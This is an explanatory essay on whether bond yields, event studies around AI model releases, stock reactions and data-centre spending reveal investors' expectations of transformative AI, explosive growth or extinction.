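Even with no transformative AI, the baseline formula gives a real interest rate of 3%, nearly twice the actual yield at the end of 2022. Something outside the formula, such as an ageing population saving for retirement, was already holding rates down. A large change in yields is therefore better evidence about AI than their level.

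### Rates have risen, but AI may not be the reason

Long-term rates have risen since the start of the decade. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) study the neutral rate, the short-term real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. Their four estimates of it rose by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points between their lows in 2020–21 and September 2025. The daily changes they report imply that the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasuries rose by about 1.5 percentage points from January 2020.

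MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that ordinary long-term Treasury yields had reached multiyear highs by September 2026. But the 30-year inflation-protected yield is still in the low single digits, far below what the formula gives for explosive growth. In March, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations "aren't showing up yet in interest rates", according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

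Christensen and Rudebusch find little evidence that the rise in the neutral rate is an early sign that investors expect faster growth. They found that 52 pieces of news about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, based on the total change in their estimates over the three days around each one. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around releases of major AI models. Most of the rise also happened between 2021 and 2023, and few investors paid attention to AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

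Their method would miss beliefs that changed gradually, for example as investors used AI at work. The data also end in September 2025, before much of the hyperscalers' borrowing. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest other possible causes, including weaker foreign demand for Western assets, compensation for inflation risk and investment in clean energy.

AI can also raise rates even if no one expects it to transform the economy. If companies want to borrow another $500bn for data centres, they have to persuade savers to lend it, and yields may rise across the bond market as a result. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, attributes higher American real rates to AI, defence and the return of manufacturing, all of which compete for scarce savings. In June, Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) also linked higher Treasury yields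 partly to the surge in bond sales.

The bond manager PIMCO considered that explanation overstated and mainly blamed changing expectations about Federal Reserve policy. PIMCO bought most of the debt for Meta's Hyperion campus, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But MSCI also sees limits to the effect. AI bonds compete most directly with Treasuries when investors consider them almost as safe, and hyperscalers' credit spreads have been widening.

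Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI should raise or lower the neutral rate. Governor Michael Barr expects companies to invest more and households to save less, and he modestly raised his estimate of the rate in 2025. Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to increase the economy's productive capacity enough for the Fed to keep rates lower without causing inflation. Bond yields therefore partly reflect investors' guesses about which view will guide policy.

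### Growth may come as new goods

In the formula, growth means more of the same goods. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person who already has enough food and clothing gains little from more of them. But if AI led to a $200,000 treatment that added 20 healthy years of life, people would have a strong reason to save for it.

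Chow and colleagues accept that new goods can keep extra money valuable no matter how rich people become, as the economist Philip Trammell has shown. Aligned AI would then have no effect on real rates, though extinction risk would still raise them. The same is true if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's.

However, new goods would have to be extraordinarily attractive to completely offset the effect of explosive growth on interest rates. Ten years of 30% growth makes an economy nearly 14 times as large, yet an extra dollar would have to be worth almost as much to people as it would have been without that growth. New goods could more easily offset the effect of a rise in growth from 2% to 4%.

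### A race to own AI labour

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a different reason to save. In the model, AI eventually replaces all human workers, and their former wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when the technology arrives. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

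Everyone therefore tries to accumulate capital before that day. Because they all do this, nobody gets ahead, and they all give up consumption for nothing. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

More saving raises interest rates here, rather than lowering them as it usually does, because capital comes with a claim on future AI labour and bonds do not. If a machine earns 2% a year and the chance of gaining AI labour is worth another 9%, nobody would hold a bond that paid less than 11%. Each machine earns less as people buy more of them, but bonds still have to compensate lenders for giving up the claim on AI labour.

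The result therefore depends on treating bonds and capital differently. If bonds counted equally towards a household's share, they would not have to pay an extra return, and the additional saving would push interest rates down. In practice, bondholders can sell their bonds and buy shares in AI companies, though perhaps not at the old price once the news is out.

The model also assumes that every household believes timelines taken from an AI forecaster or the forecasting site Metaculus. Maresca acknowledges that most households probably don't. Real rates are far below 10%, so either few investors hold these beliefs or most don't expect ownership of AI to work as the model assumes.

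### Workers who save because they might lose their jobs

Maresca reached nearly the opposite result in 2026. In the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The simple formula would give a rate of 12% at 11% growth.

Saving by worried workers can produce this result. Suppose a worker who spends $100,000 a year expects AI to change that to either $350,000 or $50,000, with equal probability. The average is $200,000, twice what the worker spends today. But if σ is 1, an extra dollar would be worth 0.29 times as much to the worker as a dollar today in the good case and 2 times as much in the bad case, or 1.14 times as much on average. The worker would therefore save even at a zero interest rate.

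Safe bonds are good protection against losing a job, so workers would accept a low return on them. Shares offer less protection because their value is uncertain. In the new model, the extra return investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If this happened, raising money would be expensive for AI labs even with government yields close to zero. Peterson's reference case, by comparison, uses a required return of 15%.

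Chow and colleagues had already considered unequal gains in 2023. They argued that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would still rise if the wealthy expected to get much richer. They also doubted that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

The first reply works only if the wealthy can borrow as much as workers want to save. The 2023 paper notes that, in models with limits on borrowing, the person most eager to save sets the interest rate. If AI threatens most people's wages, that person could well be a worker. But job insecurity can't offset the effect of extinction risk in the same way, because savings are useless to someone who doesn't survive.

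### Wealthy owners who keep saving

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) looks at the owners of capital instead of workers. AI shifts income towards owners, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. If owners save 40% of any extra income and workers save 5%, moving 10% of national income from workers to owners would raise saving by 3.5% of national income. This would tend to lower interest rates.

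Interest rates can rise early in an AI boom because optimism about AI leads companies to build, and their owners have to postpone their own spending to pay for it. Once enough capital is in place, the economy can settle at a lower real rate than before, with higher wages. A successful AI boom could therefore come with a rise in yields followed by a fall.

Caballero describes an economy that builds up a large stock of AI capital, rather than one that grows by 30% a year or ends in human extinction. For yields to stay low under explosive growth, capital owners would have to keep saving eagerly even as they became much richer each year.

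### Growth makes government debt safer

A Treasury yield is the safe interest rate plus a premium for the risks of lending to the government. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) argues that AI could lower this premium, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. According to official US budget estimates, growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower each year would reduce revenue by $572bn over a decade but mandatory spending by only $43bn.

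By one estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3tn to the value of American government debt, which is now about $32tn. Ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully accounted for this. With an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth, the debt would reach 124% of GDP by 2055 instead of 172%.

About two-fifths of the fall in yields would come from lower expected inflation, which doesn't affect inflation-protected bonds. The benefit could also disappear if Congress spent the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

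Lustig and colleagues accept that faster growth raises the safe rate, and their calculation includes this effect. Their explanation works well for a modest acceleration, when a fall in the risk of government debt could more than offset a small rise in the safe rate. It works much less well for explosive growth, because government debt can at best become completely safe, while 30% growth would add 28 percentage points to the safe rate in the baseline formula.

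### Why traders might not correct the price

If the market is wrong about AI, traders who know better should be able to profit, and their trades should move yields to the right level. Profiting from such a mistake is harder with a 30-year bond than with most investments.

Consider an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment of $100 in 30 years. At a real yield of 2% it costs $55.21. A trader who thinks the yield should be 4% can borrow the bond, sell it and plan to buy it back later for less. The trader's profit depends on how long other investors take to agree:

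| When the yield rises to 4% | Price of the bond | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $30.83 | 44% |
| After 10 years | $45.64 | 17% |
| After 15 years | $55.53 | −1% |

These figures leave out interest on the sale proceeds and the cost of borrowing the bond. The gain shrinks the longer others take to notice, because a bond's price rises towards $100 as its payment date approaches. If they take 15 years, the trader can be right about AI and still make nothing.

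The trader could also run out of money first. If the yield fell to 1% during the first year, the bond's price would rise to about $75 and the trader would have lost 36%. A fund manager's clients would probably withdraw their money long before the forecast came true. Traders who predict company profits well can prove it every quarter and attract more money to invest, but nobody can build a similar record on transformative AI because it would arrive only once.

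Investors would also have little time to enjoy their winnings. The money would be useless after extinction and would matter much less in a world of enormous abundance, so the trade is worth making only if other investors change their minds well before the technology arrives.

People who expect transformative AI could instead borrow now, spend the money and repay it once they are rich, or not at all. This would work even if nobody else changed their mind. But banks rarely make large 30-year loans without security, and no household can borrow as cheaply as the US government. A few thousand believers who saved less would have almost no effect on a $32tn market. Pension funds and insurers would keep buying long bonds even if their managers had never thought about AI.

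Low yields are weaker evidence against short AI timelines than the usual case for efficient markets suggests. They reflect the expectations of the people who own most of the world's savings, and those people may know very little about AI.

### What a low or high yield can rule out

The formula's results of 8% and 31% assume that everyone agrees about the future, but investors might think transformative AI is possible but unlikely. The table applies the same model, with σ at 1, to different probabilities of transformative AI. These calculations are new, not taken from Chow and colleagues. In the growth case, the economy grows by 2% a year for 20 years and then by 30% a year for ten.

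| Probability within 30 years | 30-year real yield, explosive growth | 30-year real yield, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 11.3% |

A 10% chance of either outcome raises the yield by less than half a percentage point, because savers still have to prepare for the other 90% of cases. Starting the explosive growth earlier barely changes this result. The 30-year real yield rose by more than 1.6 percentage points between March and December 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation. Nobody could detect the effect of a 10% chance of extinction among movements of that size.

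Yields on shorter-term bonds are more sensitive to short AI timelines. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the ten-year real yield by about 1.1 percentage points. But ten-year yields also respond more to central banks, so the effect of AI expectations is still hard to separate from that of ordinary policy changes.

Today's low yields are good evidence that the investors who hold most bonds do not confidently expect extinction, or explosive growth whose benefits are widely shared, within 30 years. They are also hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that either has an even chance of happening, unless one of the mechanisms above offsets much of the rise in yields that this belief would cause. But they don't rule out a widespread belief in a 10% chance, or a strong belief in economic growth of 3–4% a year. They also don't rule out transformative AI, since investors could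 be wrong.

High yields would be even harder to interpret. A real yield of 5% could mean that investors saw a 50% chance of explosive growth or a 50% chance of extinction, because both make saving less worthwhile. Yields could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government deficits. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an older estimate that each extra percentage point of projected deficit, as a share of GDP, adds about 0.25 points to long-term real rates. At that rate, an eight-point increase in the projected deficit would raise yields by two points, about as much as a 50% chance of explosive growth. Most later estimates are much smaller, but deficits are only one of several possible causes.

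If investors came to expect transformative AI soon, data centres would become more expensive to finance. At an interest rate five percentage points higher, repaying Hyperion's debt over 20 years would take not $2.5bn a year but about $3.6bn, which is more than Meta's rent of $3.1bn.

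## How bond and share prices react to AI news

Many things besides AI affect the level of long-term interest rates, so some researchers use event studies, which look at how prices change around dated news. Suppose the 30-year Treasury yield falls from 4.5% to 4.4% after a lab releases a model. The fall might be due to the release, an inflation report in the same week, or chance. Researchers average the change over many releases, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out, and compare this average with the changes around randomly chosen dates.

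Investors form expectations about a model before its release, so prices should move only if the model differs from those expectations (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). A model that is much better than the last one can push AI shares down if investors expected more.

### Bond yields around 30 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

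Yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, measured from 30 trading days before a release, and were still down 30 trading days (about six weeks) after it. The standard formula predicts that yields should rise if AI progress makes investors expect explosive growth or extinction. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews calls the direction "very, very surprising". The article mistakenly says that bond prices fell. Bond prices rise when yields fall, and a fall of 0.1 percentage points adds about 3% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years.

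Most of the decline begins 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain some of this, because labs often show models to outsiders early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But a fall that starts two or three weeks early could also have a cause unrelated to the model.

### Could the fall be chance?

To test this, Andrews and Farboodi pick as many random trading days in each year as there were releases, calculate the change in yields around those days, and repeat this 5,000 times. With the 30-day window, only about 2% of the random sets produced a fall in the ten-year Treasury yield as large as the one around the actual releases. Doubling that share, to allow for equally unusual rises, gives a p-value of 0.04. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that a result isn't due to chance.

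Random dates would be a poor comparison if labs time their releases in response to one another. Another test therefore keeps the actual release dates and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This requires a long stretch of data after each release, so the test leaves out releases after early July 2025.

Andrews and Farboodi also sort the releases by how Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed around them. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases (good news about AI progress) and later around 13 (bad news). The table gives p-values corrected for testing many maturities at once.

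| Releases | Trading days each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with good news | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence is good for the releases that brought forecasts forward, at least over the shorter window. Over the longer window, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer, the result for all 30 releases could easily be chance. Labs also released models so often in 2025 that every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of a release, so the longer window leaves no ordinary weeks for comparison. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it assumes that every release in a group has the same effect and that these effects add up.

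Other news doesn't seem to explain the pattern. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when nervous investors were buying Treasuries. But yields still fall around the good-news releases when the authors drop that date. They also fall when the authors drop any other one, two or three dates, though some of those results are no longer statistically significant. The fall remains after they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw the random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

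It is harder to explain why bad news didn't raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest those releases weren't really bad news. The probability on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the "good" ones. This is only suggestive, because that forecast was above 95% by autumn 2023 and hardly moved afterwards.

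### What the fall implies about growth and extinction

Andrews and Farboodi infer beliefs from the fall using a version of the formula from the previous section, r = ρ + δ + g/σ. Here δ is the annual chance of any outcome that makes savings pointless, such as extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs money. They set σ at 0.5.

Inflation-protected yields for the period starting ten years after a release fell by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. Investors may have lowered δ by 0.098 points, or they may have lowered expected growth by 0.049 points a year, because dividing growth by 0.5 doubles its effect on the interest rate. Any combination of the two with the same total effect fits equally well, so the yields can't show which belief changed.

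However, extinction and abundance can't fully explain the price changes. If everyone dies, ordinary and inflation-protected bonds become equally worthless, so a change in that risk should not affect their relative price. But long-term ordinary bonds gained value compared with protected ones. Investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps future inflation.

The implied changes also look too large when added up. Over 30 releases, they come to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. For that chance to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have put it at 2.93% or more to begin with, which amounts to at least 59% over 30 years. Real yields in 2022 were far too low for investors to have believed that. Christensen and Rudebusch, who looked only at the three days around each release, found a much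 smaller total fall. Either yields recover between releases, or much of the movement in the longer windows has little to do with AI.

Yields could also fall while investors become more optimistic about growth, for instance if AI makes workers save more, enriches people who already save a lot, or makes government debt safer. In their own study of 17 releases, Lustig and colleagues found that the ten-year yield fell, and they favour the safer-debt explanation. But the price of insurance against an American government default barely moved around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, which is some evidence against that explanation.

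### How the result has changed since 2025

The direction of the result has stayed the same across three versions of the paper, but its size and interpretation have changed. The growth figures below all use the 2026 version's value for σ.

| Version | Releases | Labs | Implied fall in annual chance of an extreme outcome | Or implied fall in annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 | 5 | 0.132 points | 0.066 points |
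| September 2025 | 15 | 5 | 0.208 points | 0.104 points |
| July 2026 | 30 | 4 | 0.098 points | 0.049 points |

Some of the change comes from differences in method. The first version used ordinary Treasuries with maturities of up to ten years, while the latest uses inflation-protected bonds of up to 20 years and leaves out DeepSeek.

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) concluded that recent models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. It also found that bond yields moved no more than usual around model releases, though the moves were more consistently downward. If investors were learning a lot about AI on those dates, we would expect larger moves.

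Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" when the September version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper appeared. That went further than the paper, which said that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The paper's 2026 version makes the "No" harder to defend, because yields fell most when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster than expected. If yields had fallen because the new models disappointed investors, they should have fallen most around the bad-news releases.

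### Open and closed models

Some labs publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run or modify it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the bond study with 23 of these open-weight releases and 24 closed ones. By 15 trading days after a release, the 30-year Treasury yield had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points if the model was closed and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points if it was open. When the study combined both kinds of release, the effect was close to zero.

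The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the rise after open releases, which is indistinguishable from chance in some of Björkegren's checks. The difference doesn't seem to come from model quality or from many open models being Chinese. When Andrews and Farboodi added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was weaker.

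Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one would make investors expect faster growth and the other slower growth. Investors may be reacting to who will benefit. An open model lets many more companies build their own AI products, and those companies might borrow to do so, which would raise yields. Björkegren acknowledges that the release dates might also coincide with other market movements, a serious possibility with only about two dozen releases in each group.

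### DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia shares

DeepSeek published R1, an open model, on 20 January 2025. A week later, in the best-known market reaction to an AI release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, a loss of $589bn in market value according to a news report that Björkegren cites.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) attributes the fall mainly to cost. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, against $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6m, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79m. If labs could build leading models that cheaply, they might need far fewer chips. However, DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research, and later analyses questioned the company's claims.

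The feared collapse in demand didn't happen. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44bn in the three months to April 2025 to $82bn a year later. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it, and newer models used more computing power for each task. A very large price fall can therefore be a poor forecast, though selling wasn't necessarily foolish, since investors may have been right to see a new risk even though it didn't materialise.

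### Why a share price is hard to interpret

The company in the earlier example is worth $100bn because investors expect profits of $10bn a year forever and want a 10% return. A 17% drop like Nvidia's would cut its valuation to $83bn, and different changes in investors' views could each explain a drop of that size. Investors may now expect profits of only $8.3bn a year. They may expect the same profits but think them riskier, and want a return of about 12%. Or they may see a 17% chance that a competitor will soon take the whole business.

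AI progress can also push these factors in opposite directions, as faster growth does with profits and required returns. A better model from OpenAI may increase demand for Nvidia's chips while hurting Google. This may be why Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around the 30 releases they studied, even though bond yields fell.

Comparing companies can help separate the explanations. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Like R1, it performed nearly as well as the best models, but its price advantage was much smaller. Taboga found that running a standard set of tests cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The American market fell by about as much as it had after R1, but different companies lost the most value.

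| Change in share price or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not listed | −35.1% |

The company that sells chips lost value after R1, which fits a fear of lower demand for computing power. After Kimi K3, the losses were at independent Chinese labs selling similar models, which fits a fear of competition. Shares in Alibaba, which has other businesses, hardly moved. Taboga warns that none of this proves cause and effect. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the US-Iran war was escalating again.

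### The software sell-off of early 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapt Claude Cowork, its workplace assistant, to fields such as law and finance. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15% the following Tuesday (Zahn, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, 2026). Investors feared that AI tools would make much business software obsolete (Nolan, *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, 2026). That Thursday, Anthropic launched a model aimed at financial work, and financial-services shares fell too (Semafor, *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work*, 2026).

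The plugins can't have caused all of the losses. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index lost about $830bn over six straight sessions ending on 4 February. The run began on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plugins. Tech Newsday's *Software shares drop as AI agents rattle investors* (2026) also blames the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can draft emails and book travel. The timing still suggests that the plugins made the fall worse, especially for legal publishers, whose products they resembled most.

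Later news had a less obvious effect. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) compares eight companies that service older computer systems with 16 financial firms that rely on them. In the three days around an AI-agent announcement on 24 February, the service companies' shares barely moved on average, while the financial firms' shares did worse. This is weak evidence because it covers so few companies and a single date, but if investors had simply feared that AI would replace software suppliers, we would expect the service companies' shares to have done worse than the financial firms'.

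### Which companies investors expect to gain

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, investors favoured companies whose employees did work that AI might take over. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that shares in the companies with the most exposed workforces gained 5% in two weeks relative to those with the least exposed. A later version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), separates this from the effect of selling AI products. The gain was larger for companies with a lot of data.

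These companies stood to save on wages, but AI threatened the products that the software companies of 2026 sold. A law firm and a legal publisher may both have staff whose work AI can do, but the publisher also risks losing its customers. The same advance in AI can therefore raise one company's share price and lower another's.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by how closely their shares follow weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. From January 2024 to April 2026, shares in the top fifth of companies outperformed those in the bottom fifth by 0.6% a week. Around releases by leading labs, the gap was 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known patterns in share returns. The adjusted figure is only marginally statistically significant.

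This extra return could be compensation for risk, if shares that depend on AI would do badly when investors most needed the money. It could also mean that investors kept raising their profit forecasts for these companies. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of it, because a gap of 0.6% a week compounds to about 37% a year, far more than investors normally require for taking risk. More than half of the weekly gap remains after excluding the weeks of major releases, so investors seem to learn about AI gradually as well as on launch days. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use, and developers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

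### Why price changes don't give dates

These reactions are good evidence that investors pay attention to AI and have definite views about which companies it threatens. The bond results are weaker evidence that they expect AI to affect the wider economy. But an event study measures how much beliefs changed, not what they were beforehand. In the standard formula, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the ten-year real yield could mean that investors who were fairly relaxed about AI had lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years from 3% to 2%, or that deeply worried investors had lowered theirs from 30% to 29.3%.

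Comparing short- and long-term bond yields doesn't clearly show when investors expect AI to affect the economy. In 2025 Farboodi told MIT Sloan that short-term yields had hardly changed, which suggested that investors expected AI's effects in a few years rather than immediately. The 2026 results fit that pattern less well. Around good-news releases, inflation-protected yields fell most at short maturities, and even the one-year Treasury yield fell noticeably. Investors may have come to expect AI's effects sooner, or they may have been reacting to what they thought the Federal Reserve would do next.

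Share prices are no better a guide to investors' AI timelines. The company in the earlier example earns $10bn a year and is worth $100bn. If investors become certain that AI will end its profits in 20 years, its value falls by 15%. It falls by the same amount if they see a one-in-five chance that AI will end its profits in three years and otherwise expect no change. Thomson Reuters' fall of more than 15% could therefore have come from investors with very different timelines.

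## When investor enthusiasm misleads, and what earlier booms left behind

A company can spend $100bn on data centres without expecting them to pay off. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, count capital investment as useful evidence about AI's future because it comes from "actors with skin in the game". They are right that investors have real money at risk, but investors with very different beliefs can make the same investment. Investors in past booms have also lost most of their money on technologies that later changed the economy.

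### Reasons to spend without a confident forecast

Fear of a rival is probably the most important reason companies might invest heavily without expecting large new profits. Suppose a company worth $2tn sees a 10% chance that AI will transform its main business, in which case it will lose $1.5tn of its value if it has no data centres. Building them costs $100bn, and they will earn nothing if the transformation never comes. The company should still build, because doing so avoids an expected loss of $150bn, even though it thinks there is a 90% chance of wasting the money. Its main rival can reason the same way and spend another $100bn. Anyone who worked backwards from the $200bn, as Wachter and Wachter do with the hyperscalers' capital spending, would conclude that both companies expected large new profits.

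A company may also buy something early to keep its options open. Suppose $10bn of land and power connections would let it build a data centre in two years, and that data centre would be worth $30bn more than it cost if demand arrived. If the chance of that demand is 40%, the site is worth $12bn, so the company buys it even though it probably won't need it. This works much better for land and power, which keep their value, than for chips. Most of the spending goes on chips and other equipment, so keeping options open can explain only the smaller part of it.

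Executives may gain more from building than their shareholders do. Much of their pay comes in shares, which rise with enthusiasm for AI. A board will also more easily forgive an executive who overspent along with everyone else than one who was alone in missing the boom. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". Amodei is not a neutral source, because he competes with these companies for capital.

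The largest technology companies also used to have more cash than obvious ways to spend it. Competition regulators made big takeovers difficult, and the main alternative was to return the money to shareholders. Managers who would rather run a larger company may accept a lower return on that cash than shareholders would. This explanation fits 2024 much better than 2026, because Alphabet now sells shares and bonds to pay for its expansion rather than just using spare cash.

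Finally, forecasts and investment can reinforce each other. Forecasters often predict when advanced AI will arrive by extrapolating growth in computing power and hardware spending, and Sarma and colleagues observe that such models increasingly shape investment. If a forecast leads investors to supply another $500bn, adding that spending to the model will produce an earlier date, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The earlier date may be right, since the extra computing power could speed up development, but it isn't independent support for the investors' view. Corporate forecasts have the same problem. A chip designer bases its sales forecast on hyperscalers' plans, the hyperscalers base their plans partly on orders from AI labs, and the labs can place those orders only if investors keep funding them.

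### A lab that buys less than it believes in

In the same interview, Amodei gave roughly even odds that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one or two years, or perhaps three. Patel asked why, then, Anthropic wasn't buying all the compute it could. Amodei replied that revenue might lag the technology by a year or two, conceivably by five, while Anthropic has to reserve data centres one or two years ahead.

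Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10bn a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1tn, enough to pay for $1tn of compute a year. But if the company bought that much compute and revenue reached only $800bn, no hedge could save it from bankruptcy, Amodei said in remarks that Fortune (2026) also reported. The table applies different growth rates to his starting figure and compares buying $1tn of compute a year with buying $300bn.

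| Revenue growth | Revenue pace, end of 2027 | Shortfall with $1tn of compute | Shortfall with $300bn of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1,000bn | none | none |
| About ninefold a year | $800bn | $200bn | none |
| Fivefold a year | $250bn | $750bn | $50bn |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100bn | $900bn | $200bn |

Anthropic plans for a worse outcome than it expects, because buying too much computing capacity could destroy the company, while buying too little would only lose it sales. The commitments in its prospectus average $117bn a year from late 2027 to 2030, about an eighth of the $1tn that continued tenfold growth would justify.

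Patel objected that Anthropic's purchases looked like those of someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. Amodei disagreed, saying it was hard to see how AI could fail to bring in trillions before 2030. The purchases can't show which timeline Anthropic believes, because a lab that expected the revenue soon but feared bankruptcy would place similar orders to one that expected it later.

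Profits are also hard to interpret. Amodei argued that a lab makes a loss when it has overestimated demand and a profit when it has underestimated demand, because customers then use capacity it had meant for research. In its third quarter, however, Anthropic underestimated demand and still made an operating loss.

### How a boom and bust can happen without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows that shares in a new technology can soar and then collapse even if investors are rational throughout. In the model, nobody knows how much a new technology will raise productivity when it appears. A few small companies try it while investors watch the results. After eight years, the rest of the economy decides whether to adopt it permanently, at a cost of 10% of its capital. At the start, the chance of adoption is only about 2%.

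Uncertainty initially makes the small companies more valuable. Suppose a company's profits are equally likely to grow at 0% or 10% a year for 20 years. They would end up either unchanged or 6.7 times as large, which averages 3.9 times. Steady growth at the average rate of 5% would multiply them by only 2.7. Investors are happy to pay for the chance of high growth because the company is a tiny part of what they own.

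The risk spreads as adoption becomes more likely. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, a disappointment would hurt almost everything investors own, so holding other shares no longer protects them. They therefore require a higher return, which lowers prices. Good news about the technology raises expected profits, but it also makes adoption more likely, which raises the return investors require. Prices usually rise at first, while the effect on profits is larger, and fall later, when the effect on required returns is larger.

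The size of the second effect is easiest to see when the economy is on the verge of adopting the technology. Dividing Pástor and Veronesi's formula for share prices with adoption by their formula without it gives:

> price with adoption / price without adoption = e^(−γA²σ²)

Here γ measures how much investors dislike risk, σ is their remaining uncertainty about the annual productivity gain, and A converts an annual gain into its total effect over the remaining years. In the main version, γ is 4 and A is about 18. If σ is 2 percentage points, the exponent is about −0.53, so adoption lowers the small companies' share prices by about 41%, although their expected profits are practically the same.

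Investors in the model never expect this fall. Across 50,000 simulated histories, they earn on average exactly the return they require. The boom and bust appear only in the histories that end in adoption, the ones people later call technological revolutions.

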